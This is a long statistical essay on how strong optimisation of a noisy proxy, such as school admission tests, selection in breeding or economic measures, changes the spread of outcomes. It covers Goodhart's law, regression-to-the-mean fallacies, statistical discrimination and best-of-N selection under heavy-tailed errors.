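# How strong optimisation of a proxy changes the spread of outcomes across a population

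## Proxies, optimisation and ways to measure spread

A proxy is a measurable quantity that people pursue in place of something they value but cannot easily measure. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth gives the examples of schools that care about education and look at test scores, governments that care about welfare and track gross domestic product, and universities that care about good research and count citations. The usual question is whether pushing hard on a proxy makes the average level of the valued thing rise, stall or fall. A separate question is whether it brings people's outcomes closer together or drives them further apart, either of which may happen while the average rises.

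### A school admissions test

Suppose a selective school wants pupils who will do well in its courses. How well an applicant would do is the target value, V. The school cannot observe V in advance, so it sets a test, and the score is the proxy, P. In the simplest model

P = V + E,

where E is the error: lucky guesses, a bad night's sleep, a tutor who happened to set a similar question the week before. Let V have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 12 (the standard deviation is the typical distance from the mean, and its square is the variance). Let E have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 9, and let it be independent of V. Variances of independent quantities add, so the scores have a variance of 144 + 81 = 225 and a standard deviation of 15.

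The reliability of the test, r, is the share of the variance in scores that comes from the target value: r = Var(V)/Var(P) = 144/225 = 0.64. If V and E are both normally distributed, each additional point on the test raises the expected V by r points. An applicant who scores 130, thirty points above the mean, has an expected V of 100 + 0.64 × 30, or about 119.

Independence is a strong assumption, because families who can pay for good teaching can often pay for test coaching too, and then V and E rise together. For that case, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, derive an exchange rate at very high cut-offs of (Var(V) + Cov(V,E))/Var(P), where the covariance, Cov, measures how far V and E move together. In the school example, a covariance of 36 lowers the rate from 0.64 to about 0.61. A modest negative covariance would raise it.

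Optimisation pressure is how strongly the school, or anyone else, selects for P or tries to raise it. A school that admits the top tenth of applicants applies more pressure than one that admits the top half. Pressure also increases when a school considers more applicants for the same number of places, or when those places matter so much that families reorganise their children's lives around the test.

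### Scores, target values and rewards

People arguing about optimisation and inequality often confuse the spread of proxy scores, the spread of target values and the spread of rewards based on the scores. In the example, the scores have a standard deviation of 15 and the target values have a standard deviation of 12. The rewards are places: each successful applicant gets one, and the other applicants get none.

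These spreads can change separately. If the school uses a test with no error, the standard deviation of scores drops to 12, but V does not change. The distribution of places also keeps its shape, because the school still fills the same number of them, though with partly different pupils. If the school instead halves its intake, the rewards become more concentrated, but no applicant's score or ability changes. Over several years, the rewards may also affect the target, because a place at a good school may raise V for the pupils who got one.

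### Four measures of spread

Take five people with incomes of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100 thousand a year. Their mean income is 40.

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, which here is (900 + 400 + 100 + 0 + 3,600)/5 = 1,000. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, or 31.6. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean, or 0.79. The top share is the richest group's share of all income. Here the richest fifth is one person, who has 100 out of 200, or 50%.

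The Gini coefficient is based on the gaps between pairs of people. Our World in Data's *Measuring inequality* (2023) explains it with two strangers who meet in the street and compare incomes. The Gini is the gap they should expect, divided by twice the mean. It runs from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. The ten pairs among these five people have an average gap of 40, so the Gini is 40/80 = 0.50. This calculation follows CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Unit 5 The rules of the game*, which counts only pairs of different people. If the same person can be drawn twice, the average gap falls to 32 and the Gini to 0.40. The two versions give almost the same result in a population of millions, but the difference is large enough in a small example that a reader has to know which one is in use.

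| Incomes (thousands) | Mean | Variance | Coefficient of variation | Gini (repeat draws allowed) | Top fifth's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 30, 40, 100 | 40 | 1,000 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 50% |
| Every income doubled | 80 | 4,000 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 50% |
| Every income raised by 40 | 80 | 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 35% |
| 20, 20, 20, 30, 110 | 40 | 1,240 | 0.88 | 0.38 | 55% |

The second and third rows matter because optimisation usually changes the mean. Doubling every income quadruples the variance but leaves the relative measures unchanged, while raising every income by the same amount leaves the variance unchanged but lowers the relative measures. A reported rise in inequality after a proxy is successfully optimised may therefore reflect only a higher average.

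In the last row, the poorest and the richest person have each gained 10 relative to the first row, and the two in the upper middle have each lost 10. The Gini falls, while the coefficient of variation and the top share both rise. IZA World of Labor's *Measuring income inequality* explains why. The Gini gives most weight to the middle of the distribution, while the coefficient of variation is sensitive to the rich. The Gini can be 0.5 both in an economy where half the population has nothing and in one where the poorer three-quarters split a quarter of the income. No choice of measure is neutral because, as Our World in Data notes, the formula of every such measure includes a judgement about which gaps count most.

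The same tools can measure the spread of the school's rewards. If one applicant in ten gets a place and all places are equally good, the Gini of places is 0.9, however close the scores are. In such cases, inequality depends mostly on the rule for sharing the prize. CORE Econ calculates a Gini of only 0.06 for the spoils of the pirate ship Royal Rover under its crew's written articles. When two British navy ships captured a Spanish treasure ship, their ordinary crew members received about a quarter of the income, and the rest went to the captains and a few officers.

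### Spread within groups and between them

Total variance is the sum of two parts, the average variance within groups and the variance of the group means, both weighted by group size. If the people who earn 10, 20 and 30 live in one town and those who earn 40 and 100 live in another, the town means are 20 and 70. The variance within towns is 400 and the variance between them is 600, which add up to the 1,000 in the table. If a policy brought both town means to 40 without changing the income gaps within either town, the total variance would fall to 400.

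The Theil index, a common measure of relative inequality, can be split in a similar way. Brookings' *The present and future of global inequality* attributes more than half of global inequality in spending to gaps within countries. For an admissions test, the groups might be admitted and rejected applicants, or coached and uncoached ones, and a single policy can reduce one part of the variance while increasing the other.

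### Light and heavy tails

A distribution has a light tail if extreme values become rare at least exponentially fast. Normally distributed test scores are an example. About one applicant in 44 scores above 130, which is two standard deviations above the mean. About one in 32,000 scores above 160, which is twice as far from the mean, so scores that high are roughly 700 times rarer.

Heavy tails thin out more slowly. The standard example is the Pareto distribution, which economists often use to model large fortunes. In a version where the share of people above a level x is (minimum/x)², one person in a hundred has more than ten times the minimum, and one in four hundred has more than twenty times. Doubling x always cuts the share above it to a quarter. The top 1% hold 10% of the total. The Gini of this distribution is a moderate 1/3, but its variance is infinite, so the coefficient of variation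 in a sample tends to keep climbing as the sample grows. With heavy tails, the choice of measure alone can therefore determine how large the spread appears.

### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a pattern in past data is likely to break down once the authorities use it to steer the economy. The popular version, which Keith Hoskin formulated and Marilyn Strathern spread, is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

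- Regressional: whoever selects for a high proxy also selects for high error, so the school's top scorers are on average luckier than the rest as well as better.
- Extremal: very high scores may lie in a region where the link between score and ability, learned from ordinary applicants, no longer holds.
- Causal: the institution intervenes and alters the link itself, as when teachers train general test-taking skill and two tests that used to agree begin to agree less.
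- Adversarial: other people with aims of their own respond to the measure, like the (possibly legendary) breeders in colonial India who raised cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones.

Several of these can operate at once, and Manheim and Garrabrant regard the regressional effect as unavoidable for any inexact measure.

None of the four implies that the target must get worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak law, under which optimising the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong law, under which it does harm. They prove that which law holds depends on the tail of the error distribution. Majka and El-Mhamdi add a benign case, which includes the school test. As the cut-off rises, the correlation between score and ability among those above it shrinks towards zero, but their average ability keeps rising.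 The same paper also contains a strong case, in which the target is light-tailed and the errors are heavy-tailed and tend to be largest where the target is smallest. In that case, the expected target falls to its minimum as the cut-off rises.

### The claim about wealth, and the opposite expectation

The machine-learning researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2022) argues in a well-known essay, *Too much efficiency makes everything worse*, that effective optimisation of a proxy eventually makes results on the goal worse, often much worse. One of his eight illustrations describes over-optimisation driving people apart. The goal is to distribute labour and resources according to the needs of society, the proxy is capitalism, and the result is "massive wealth disparities", with incomes ranging from hundreds of dollars a year to hundreds of dollars a second. He introduces the illustrations as "possibly facile".

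That caution is fair, because capitalism is not a score that anyone assigns to people, so it is hard to say what V, P and E would be. The essay's general argument is about a goal that deteriorates, which is a claim about a level. Its explanation comes from machine learning and concerns the match between a model's capacity and the complexity of its task. No prediction about spread follows from the essay.

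The richest tenth of the world's population own 75% of its wealth and the poorest half own 2%, according to the Irish Examiner's *Just 0.001% hold three times the wealth of poorest half of humanity*, an article on the World Inequality Report 2026, which also found that wealth inequality is increasing rapidly. Consumption, however, has become more equal. Brookings finds that the poorest half's share of world spending rose from 7% in 2000 to 12% in 2025, while the share of the top 1% fell. These figures don't show that a proxy caused either trend.

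Selection by an admissions test can make the admitted pupils more alike than the applicants were, while also separating them from everyone else. If the school takes the top tenth, everyone it admits scored above about 119, while most of the applicants scored between 70 and 130. This narrower range may seem to contradict Sohl-Dickstein's claim, but the two are compatible because the admitted pupils now have a place that the other applicants lack.

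The effect on spread depends largely on which of three things the optimiser does. The first is to choose among people, as the school does when it sets a cut-off, which changes who is in the group without changing any individual.

Optimising a proxy can change how effort is divided among people. Neth analyses a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which limited resources are divided among several features of the world, and a feature may be one person's well-being. When the proxy reaches its maximum, every feature it omits is at its lowest possible level. In Neth's two-feature example, the true value is x + y, the proxy is x alone, and the resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. For instance, x and y could be the progress of two pupils whose teacher is judged only on the first pupil's progress. The proxy is highest at x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0. If both pupils began at 3, their total falls from 6 to about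 4.25; if both began at 2, it rises slightly, from 4 to about 4.25. In both cases, the pupils start level and end about 4.25 apart.

The optimiser can also change how people behave, through teaching, incentives or just the announcement that a score will count. People can then work on both V and E, and the spread depends on who is able to do so. Coaching that only some families can afford may widen the differences in scores without changing ability, while a syllabus that every pupil has to learn may narrow the differences in ability.

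## Selecting people on a noisy measure

When a school admits pupils by test score, and ability and test error are both normally distributed, the strictness of the cut-off and the reliability of the test determine how able the admitted pupils are and how much their ability varies.

### Above the cut-off

The derivation is simplest in standard deviations from the mean. V then has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and so does the standardised score, Z. The correlation between them is √r, so ability splits into two parts:

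V = √r·Z + √(1 − r)·U

U is also standard normal and is independent of the score Z. It represents whatever makes applicants with the same score differ in ability. The school sees only Z, so its choice cannot affect the distribution of U.

Suppose the school admits everyone with Z above t. The mean score of the admitted pupils, m, is the height of the bell curve at t divided by the share of applicants above t. Their mean squared score is 1 + tm, so the variance of their scores is 1 + tm − m², or 1 − m(m − t). Putting this into the equation for V gives

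mean of V among the admitted = √r·m

variance of V among the admitted = r[1 − m(m − t)] + (1 − r) = 1 − r·m(m − t).

The table applies these formulas to a test with r = 0.5, in which error contributes as much variance as ability does.

| Share admitted | Cut-off, t | Mean score, m | Mean of V | Variance of V | Variance of V if the test had no error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.682 | 0.363 |
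| 10% | 1.28 | 1.75 | 1.24 | 0.585 | 0.169 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 2.67 | 1.88 | 0.548 | 0.097 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 3.37 | 2.38 | 0.534 | 0.068 |

Most of the narrowing happens while the cut-off is still low. With r = 0.5, rejecting the lower half of the applicants removes nearly a third of the variance in ability, while tightening the cut-off from the top half to the top thousandth removes only another 15% of the original variance. As t rises, m(m − t) approaches 1 and the variance approaches 1 − r, or 0.5 here. It never falls below this limit because the cut-off does not affect U. The mean has no such limit and keeps rising slowly, as does the score of the best candidate when the number of applicants grows.

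In the school example, where r is 0.64, the top tenth have a mean ability of about 117. The standard deviation of their ability is 8.2, down from 12 among all applicants, and that of their scores is 6.2, down from 15. The admitted pupils therefore vary more in ability than in score. The correlation between score and ability also falls, from 0.8 among all applicants to 0.48 among those admitted. A teacher would therefore be wrong to conclude that the entrance test was useless because it predicted results poorly within the school.

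### What happens to the rejected

These formulas describe only the people above the cut-off. The spread across the whole population also depends on what happens to everyone else. With r = 0.5 and a tenth admitted, admitted people average 1.24 and rejected people average −0.14. If nothing else happens, the total variance is still 1, because the school has only sorted people into two groups.

Now suppose good teaching raises every admitted pupil's ability by one standard deviation. The total variance rises to 1.34. If the same teaching went to the rejected applicants instead, the variance would fall to 0.84. If the rejected applicants left the population, it would fall to 0.585. The test and the cut-off are the same in every case.

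Animal breeding comes closest to removing the rejected, because rejected animals leave no offspring. Breeders call the resulting loss of genetic variance the Bulmer effect, after the statistician Michael Bulmer. Here V is an animal's breeding value, the worth of the genes it can pass on, and r is the share of variance in the measured trait that comes from those genes. *Response to genomic selection*, a paper on breeding with DNA data, writes the factor m(m − t) as k and gives its usual range as 0.7 to 0.9.

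An offspring's expected breeding value is the average of its parents' values, and averaging two unrelated parents halves the variance. In the standard model, where a trait depends on a vast number of genes with tiny effects, the shuffling of genes then adds back half the original variance each generation. If a breeder keeps the top tenth of both sexes and r starts at 0.5, the variance is 0.585 among the parents and 0.585/2 + 0.5, or 0.79, among their offspring. If the breeder repeats this every generation, the variance settles at about 0.74.

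The loss occurs because an animal with a poor variant of one gene usually needs good variants of others to be selected. Among the selected animals, good and poor variants therefore tend to occur together and partly cancel out. *Emerging issues in genomic selection* illustrates this with two genes and four equally common types, whose values are 0, 1, 1 and 2. If selection cuts the frequency of the worst type by a fraction s and raises that of the best type by the same fraction, the association between the two good variants falls from zero to −s²/16.

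The effect occurs in real herds, but it is modest. Macedo, Christensen and Legarra (2020), in *Selection and drift reduce genetic variation for milk yield*, estimated that a French breed of dairy sheep had lost about 13% of its genetic variance among females. They attributed 10% to the Bulmer effect and 3% to drift, the loss that occurs because animals in a small population become more closely related. *Short-term effects of controlled mating and selection on the genetic variance* simulated honeybee breeding and found that stricter selection reduced variance more, as the formula predicts.

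The standard model implies that genetic variance cannot fall below half of what the same genes would produce if they varied independently. But in the livestock simulated in *Effect of manipulating recombination rates on response to selection*, it fell to 47% of that level after 32 generations and 31% after 72. The model ignores linkage, the tendency of neighbouring genes on a chromosome to be inherited together, so its lower limit is unreliable for long programmes of selection.

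Copying would narrow the spread without removing anyone. If each rejected applicant became a copy of a randomly chosen admitted one, the population would have a mean of 1.24 and a variance of 0.585. Human institutions can do this only in part, for instance by training people in the best workers' methods or giving them AI tools that spread those methods.

### Sharing a fixed purse

Rewards follow different arithmetic. Suppose an institution has a fixed purse worth one unit per person in the population and divides it equally among the selected share p. Each of the selected gets 1/p and everyone else gets nothing. The mean reward is 1 and the variance is p(1/p)² − 1, or (1 − p)/p, so

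coefficient of variation of rewards = √((1 − p)/p).

The relative spread of rewards across the population is 1 when half the people are selected, 3 when 10% are selected and about 10 when 1% are selected. Selecting the top 1% instead of the top 10% more than triples this spread, but makes the people selected slightly more alike in ability.

The formula does not include reliability, because a more reliable test changes only who wins. With a reliability of r = 0.5, a little under half of the people in the top tenth by score are also in the top tenth by ability.

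The test's reliability matters when the institution repeats the contest. If a perfect test picks the same tenth of the population every year for ten years, the coefficient of variation of total rewards stays at 3. If a lottery picks a tenth at random each year, the coefficient falls to 3/√10, or about 0.95. A noisy test gives a value between the two, so more accurate selection can make lifetime rewards more unequal without changing the distribution in any single year.

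### Why regression to the mean does not bring people together

An applicant who scores 130 on the school's test has an expected ability of about 119, and so an expected score of about 119 on a second, equally reliable test. An applicant who scores 70 has an expected second score of about 81. The second set of scores still has a standard deviation of 15, like the first, because some applicants who scored near the middle on the first test have a lucky or unlucky day on the second and get very high or very low scores.

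In general, if each person's next deviation from the mean is b times the current one plus new, independent noise, then

next variance = b² × current variance + variance of the new noise.

For the two tests, b is 0.64 and the current variance is 225. The first term is 92 and the new noise adds 133, so the total is again 225.

The spread can widen even when everyone is expected to regress towards the average. Suppose firms' profit rates have a variance of 100, with b = 0.9 and new noise of variance 40. A firm 20 points above the average this year is expected to be 18 points above it next year. Yet the variance rises to 81 + 40 = 121, and if the process continues it will settle at about 211. The spread narrows only if the variance of the new noise is below (1 − b²) times the current variance, which is 19 here.

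Regression also works backwards in time. Applicants who score 130 on the second test averaged about 119 on the first. Groups sorted by their first result therefore draw together between the two tests, while groups sorted by their second result move apart, even if the overall spread never changed.

### From Secrist to Quah

Horace Secrist, a statistician at Northwestern University, overlooked this when he argued in his 1933 book *The Triumph of Mediocrity in Business* that businesses were converging. He grouped firms by their figures in the first year and found that the group averages moved closer together over time. In a review the same year, the statistician Harold Hotelling pointed out that the averages would have diverged if Secrist had grouped the firms by their figures in the last year instead. Hotelling wrote that the real test of convergence was "a consistent diminution of variance,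 not among means of groups, but among individual enterprises".

Nearly sixty years later, Friedman (1992), in *Do Old Fallacies Ever Die?*, found the same fallacy in a book on productivity by William Baumol, Sue Anne Batey Blackman and Edward Wolff, and in a review of it. Among 16 industrialised countries, those with low productivity in 1950 had grown faster up to 1979, and the reviewer thought this confirmed convergence. Friedman plotted the same growth rates against productivity in 1979. If regression to the mean alone had produced the pattern, the faster-growing countries would have been clearly more productive at the end. Japan and the United States showed convergence even on this plot, but he found almost no relationship among the other countries.

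Friedman concluded that the countries probably had converged, but that the growth plot was the wrong evidence for it. The right evidence, also in the book, was a long decline in the coefficient of variation of output per hour across the 16 countries. This evidence had two weaknesses. The economist Moses Abramovitz pointed out to Friedman that Hotelling's test assumes equal measurement error in all the years compared. Better statistics reduce the spread of measured incomes even if true incomes do not change, and Friedman thought this might explain a significant part of the decline before 1940. The other weakness, which Bradford De Long had raised in 1988, was the choice of countries. Selecting countries that ended up rich applies a cut-off to the final outcome, so they will look more alike at the end than at the start.

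Quah (1993), in *Galton's Fallacy and Tests of the Convergence Hypothesis*, applied the criticism to the growth regressions economists were then running across countries. These related a country's average growth rate to its initial income and treated a negative coefficient as proof of convergence. Using a dynamic version of the fallacy, Quah proved that the coefficient could be positive or negative while the distribution of incomes stayed the same. When he examined the distribution more directly, he found a tendency towards divergence.

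### Are countries converging now?

Economists now distinguish two kinds of convergence. Beta convergence means that poorer countries grow faster on average. Sigma convergence means that the variance of log income per head falls over time, which is essentially Hotelling's test. Beta convergence is necessary for sigma convergence but not sufficient, as the firms in the example show.

*Converging to Convergence* (Kremer, Willis and You, 2021) measures both from 1960 onwards. Incomes diverged by 0.5% a year between 1985 and 1995, then converged by 0.7% a year between 2005 and 2015, a rate that would halve a gap in log income in about a century. The richest quarter of countries grew fastest in the 1980s but have grown slowest since 2000, while growth in the other three quarters has accelerated. The paper mostly uses ten-year growth rates, because measurement error exaggerates convergence more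 in annual figures.

The standard deviation of log incomes began to fall only in the early 2000s, and only slightly. In an online reproduction of the analysis, also called *Converging to Convergence*, it rises from 0.947 in 1960 to 1.217 in 2000, then falls to 1.173 by 2017. This means a country one standard deviation above the average was about 2.6 times as rich as the average country in 1960, 3.4 times in 2000 and 3.2 times in 2017. A related teaching tool, *Beta and Sigma Convergence*, dates the peak to 2008, eight years after poorer countries had begun to grow faster. If that date is right, regression and a widening spread occurred together in the world economy for most of a decade, as they did among the firms in the example.

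The beta estimates are disputed. Acemoglu and Molina (2021), in *Converging to Converge?*, objected that the regressions lacked country fixed effects, which allow each country to have its own long-run income level. With fixed effects included, countries move towards their own levels at 10% a year or more throughout the period. Pesaran and Smith, in *The Output Convergence Debate Revisited*, also argue that standard methods substantially underestimate the speed of convergence. Kremer and his co-authors replied that fixed effects absorb the differences between countries that they wanted to study. Their reply is persuasive on the question of spread, because every country may be moving quickly towards its own long-run level while those levels remain as far apart as ever.

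Incomes can also converge because countries near the top grow more slowly. *Convergence from Above* (Imam, 2026), an IMF working paper, predicted each country's long-run income from its investment, population and education, and found that countries above their predicted level later grew more slowly. It attributes close to a third of the convergence between 1960 and 2019 to compression near the top. This estimate should be treated with some caution, because a country may be above its predicted income due to a temporary boom or an error in the data, and regression to the mean would then slow its measured growth. Still, *(In)stability in the Dynamics of the Cross-Country Distribution of Income Per Capita* (2025) also traces a change in the distribution from the mid-1990s mainly to high-income countries, although its samples are small.

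The answer also depends on whether China is counted as one country or weighted by its population of more than a billion. In a post for the University of Manchester's Global Development Institute, Paul and Sumner calculate that the Gini coefficient of average incomes, with every country counted equally, fell from about 0.60 in 1990 to 0.52 in 2015 and has been flat since. Weighted by population, it fell from about 0.68 to 0.44. Without China and India, the weighted figure rose from about 0.55 in 1990 to more than 0.62 in 2024. In a study comparing rich and poor blocs of countries, Jason Hickel and Dylan Sullivan reject the idea that poorer countries have been catching up since 1960, according to the AlphaGalileo press release *Global North-South income gap has widened dramatically*.

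The World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects* (2026) warns that developing economies other than China and India face nearly a decade of lost progress in catching up with rich countries after the shocks since 2019. Fortune (2026), citing the same report, said nearly half of all developing economies have not narrowed their income gap with rich countries since that year. The best-supported reading is that gaps between countries widened until about 2000, narrowed modestly for about a decade, and have largely stopped narrowing since. China and India account for most of the per-person improvement.

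### When the measure is noisier for one group

Abramovitz's point about years also applies to people. An entrance test may measure some groups of applicants more accurately than others, and the cut-off then treats the groups differently even if they are equally able.

Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow founded the economic theory of statistical discrimination in the early 1970s. In Phelps's version, an employer who cannot observe a worker's productivity estimates it from a noisy test score and the average for the worker's group. In 1977, Dennis Aigner and Glen Cain examined the case where two groups have the same average productivity but the test is less reliable for one of them. The employer gives less weight to scores from that group, so its members' pay rises less steeply with their scores. Average pay remains equal across the groups as long as employers care only about expected productivity.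 A cut-off removes that equality because it rewards only workers whose estimated productivity is near the top.

Suppose the school has equal numbers of local and overseas applicants, and ability in both groups has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 12. The test is in the overseas applicants' second language. Its error has a standard deviation of 5 for local applicants and 16 for overseas applicants, so their scores have standard deviations of 13 and 20, and reliabilities of 0.85 and 0.36.

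If the school admits everyone who scores above 120, it takes 6.2% of the local applicants and 15.9% of the overseas applicants, because overseas scores are more spread out. The admitted local pupils have an average ability of 122, and the admitted overseas pupils have an average of 111. A teacher who saw only the admitted pupils could easily conclude that overseas applicants were less able.

The school could instead shrink each score towards the mean according to its reliability, as a statistician would advise. The estimate of ability is 100 + r(P − 100), which has a standard deviation of 11.1 for local applicants and 7.2 for overseas applicants. A cut-off of about 111 on this estimate fills the same number of places. To reach it, a local applicant needs a score of 113 and an overseas applicant needs 131, which exactly reverses the two groups' admission rates.

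| Rule | Local applicants admitted | Overseas applicants admitted | Mean ability of all admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off on raw scores | 6.2% | 15.9% | 114.0 |
| Equal admission rates | 11.0% | 11.0% | 115.6 |
| One cut-off on shrunken estimates | 15.9% | 6.2% | 116.1 |

In *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance*, Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2020) prove a result for normal distributions in general. When a school admits fewer than half of its applicants, a raw cut-off favours the noisier group and a cut-off on shrunken estimates favours the better-measured one. Both effects reverse when the school admits more than half, because a noisy test also produces more very low scores. In this model, a quota that equalises admission rates between the groups always selects a better intake than a single raw cut-off does.

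That result depends on the groups being equally able and the test not being biased against either. It also weakens when selection has two stages. If an employer uses noisy scores to draw up a shortlist and then learns each candidate's true quality, shortlisting the groups at equal rates helps when the shortlist is very long or barely longer than the number of jobs. At lengths in between, it can do some harm, although Emelianov and his co-authors find that the losses are much smaller than the gains at other lengths.

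Shrinking the scores selects the most able intake, but the school must then reject an overseas applicant who scored 125 and admit a local applicant who scored 115. The same conflict arises when groups differ in their average qualifications. In a hiring model in *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022), an employer who follows the optimal rule may hire a candidate of one gender and reject a candidate of the other when both have the same ambiguous test result.

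A rule that favours a group may still be bad for its most able members. Consider two applicants with a true ability of 130, one local and one overseas. Under the raw cut-off, the local applicant has a 98% chance of admission and the overseas applicant 73%, even though this rule favours overseas applicants as a group. With shrunken estimates, the local applicant is almost certain to get in and the overseas applicant's chance falls to 48%. The raw rule favours overseas applicants of average ability, who have an 11% chance of admission when local applicants of the same ability have practically none. Giving overseas applicants a second test, just as noisy but with independent errors, and averaging each applicant's two scores would raise the reliability from 0.36 to 0.53.

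## What happens at the extreme top

An institution that wants a single winner selects the highest-scoring of its N candidates, which is called best-of-N selection. How much the gap between the winner's score and the rest widens as N grows depends on the tail of the score distribution.

### How the best score grows

The best of N draws tends to lie near the level that one draw in N exceeds. For an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, the share of draws above x is e^(−x), and setting this equal to 1/N gives x = ln N. For a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1 and a tail exponent of a, the share is 1/x^a, so x = N^(1/a). For a standard normal distribution, the share shrinks roughly like e^(−x²/2), so x is roughly √(2 ln N). These formulas describe how fast the maximum grows with N, and the exact averages differ somewhat. For 100 normal draws, √(2 ln N) is 3.0, while the expected maximum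 is 2.5.

| Distribution of scores | Best score grows like | Expected best of 100 | Expected best of 10,000 | Lead over the runner-up, N = 100 | Lead over the runner-up, N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | √(2 ln N) | 2.5 | 3.9 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | ln N | 5.2 | 9.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Pareto, a = 2, minimum 1 | √N | 18 | 177 | 9 | 89 |

Making the field a hundred times larger raises the best normal score by about half and the best Pareto score tenfold. With normal scores, the winner's lead shrinks as the field grows, so prizes proportional to score would barely differ between first and second place, whereas with these Pareto scores the expected best is twice the expected second-best in a field of any size.

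### What a winner is worth

If 10,000 pupils sit the school's entrance test, the top scorer has an expected score of about 158 and an expected ability of about 137. Luck accounts for 21 of the 58 points by which that score exceeds the mean. The most able pupil, who is probably someone else, has an expected ability of 146. Still, the top scorer's expected ability keeps rising as more pupils apply.

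That reassuring result depends on the errors being normally distributed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) is mainly about training language models on learned reward scores, but it also proves two theorems about plain selection above a cut-off t.

Their Theorem 6 covers light tails. It assumes that V and E are independent, that V has a finite mean and no upper bound, and that the tail of E falls faster than any exponential, meaning that the share of errors above t + 1, divided by the share above t, approaches zero as t rises. Normal errors with a standard deviation of 1 meet this last condition: about 6% of the errors above 2 also exceed 3, but only 0.3% of the errors above 5 also exceed 6. Under these assumptions, the mean V of everyone who scores above t grows without limit as t rises.

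For any level of ability c, the proof compares people below c with people above c + 1. To pass the cut-off t, someone in the lower group needs an error of more than t − c, while an error of t − c − 1 is enough for someone in the upper group. As t rises, errors above t − c become vanishingly rare relative to errors above t − c − 1, so the lower group's share of the winners shrinks towards zero. This holds for every c, so the winners' mean ability rises without limit.

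Exponential errors narrowly fail the theorem's conditions. If their mean is 1, then 37% of the errors above any level exceed it by more than 1, so the lower group never disappears. With these errors and normally distributed ability with a standard deviation of 1, the winners' mean ability levels off at one standard deviation above average as the cut-off gets stricter. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove a similar plateau for abilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, which is their example of the weak form of Goodhart's law.

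Theorem 5 covers heavy tails. V and E are again independent, and V has a finite mean. The errors must be subexponential, meaning that when the sum of two independent errors is very large, one of them almost always accounts for nearly all of it. V must also have a clearly lighter tail than the errors. Specifically, for some p greater than 1, t^p times the share of people with V above t must become negligible relative to the share of errors above t as t rises. Under these conditions, the winners' mean V approaches the population mean as t rises.

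The proof divides people into four groups by ability and asks how much each contributes to the winners' average.

- People of very low ability are too few to matter.
- People of ordinary ability can win with one enormous error.
- People of moderately high ability need a fairly large error as well, and this combination of two rare events is less likely than one enormous error.
- People whose ability alone nearly reaches the cut-off are too rare, because the tail of V is thin.

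Almost all the winners therefore have ordinary ability, and among people of ordinary ability, differences in ability hardly affect the chance of winning. If errors follow the Pareto distribution with a = 2, someone 3 points more able than average is twice as likely as an average person to score above 10, but only 6% more likely to score above 100. With normal errors of standard deviation 1, the more able person would be about 170 billion times as likely to score above 10.

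The next table gives an example of this case, in which the errors follow a Pareto distribution and V is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Cut-off | Share selected | Mean score of the selected | Mean V of the selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 39% | 3.7 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 17% | 5.3 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 4.6% | 9.5 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 1% | 20 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 200 | 0.02 |

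The institution does best by selecting roughly a fifth of the candidates. Selecting fewer raises the average score of those chosen but lowers their average ability. When errors were normally distributed and as variable as ability, the top 1% had a mean ability (V) of 1.88.

A reliable proxy gives only limited protection against heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-N selection with up to 65,536 candidates. In most of the simulations, the errors had half the standard deviation of V, which makes the reliability 0.8. With normal errors, the winner's V rose steadily with N. With heavier-tailed errors of the same standard deviation, it usually peaked at N of about 100 to 1,000 and then declined. With errors from the Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that its variance is infinite, selection hardly raised V.

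### The strong form

El-Mhamdi and Hoang find the same rise and fall when the target is bounded and the errors follow a power law. They call this the strong form of Goodhart's law and say it occurs when the correlation between score and target turns negative among the winners.

In the Pareto example, errors above x average 2x. A winner of ability v needed an error of at least t − v to pass the cut-off t, so their expected score is v + 2(t − v), or 2t − v. More able winners needed less luck, so they tend to have lower scores. If the institution then ranks the winners by the same scores, it will tend to put the less able ones first.

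Extreme selection does worse here than milder selection, but no worse than choosing at random, because the winners' mean V falls from its peak only to the population average. The outcome reverses if the target, V, has the heavier tail. If both tails also follow power laws, the correlation among the winners approaches 1, and the top scorers are the ablest people.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn that selecting a smaller share of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between score and target, can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.9, the smallest justified share would be about half the candidates, and selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. As a general rule, this is far too cautious. In one of their own examples, where both tails follow power laws, the formula gives a limit of one in 256, but the harm appears only when the selected share falls to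 about one in four million.

The limit is hard to find because it depends on errors too rare to appear in most samples. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that developers of general-purpose AI cannot locate the limit in advance, and that the strong form is plausibly the default under heavy optimisation. The simulations by Kwa and his co-authors support the first claim, since errors with the same variance produced peaks at very different values of N. Assessing the second claim requires evidence about the errors of particular systems, which the theorems do not provide.

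### When error depends on the target

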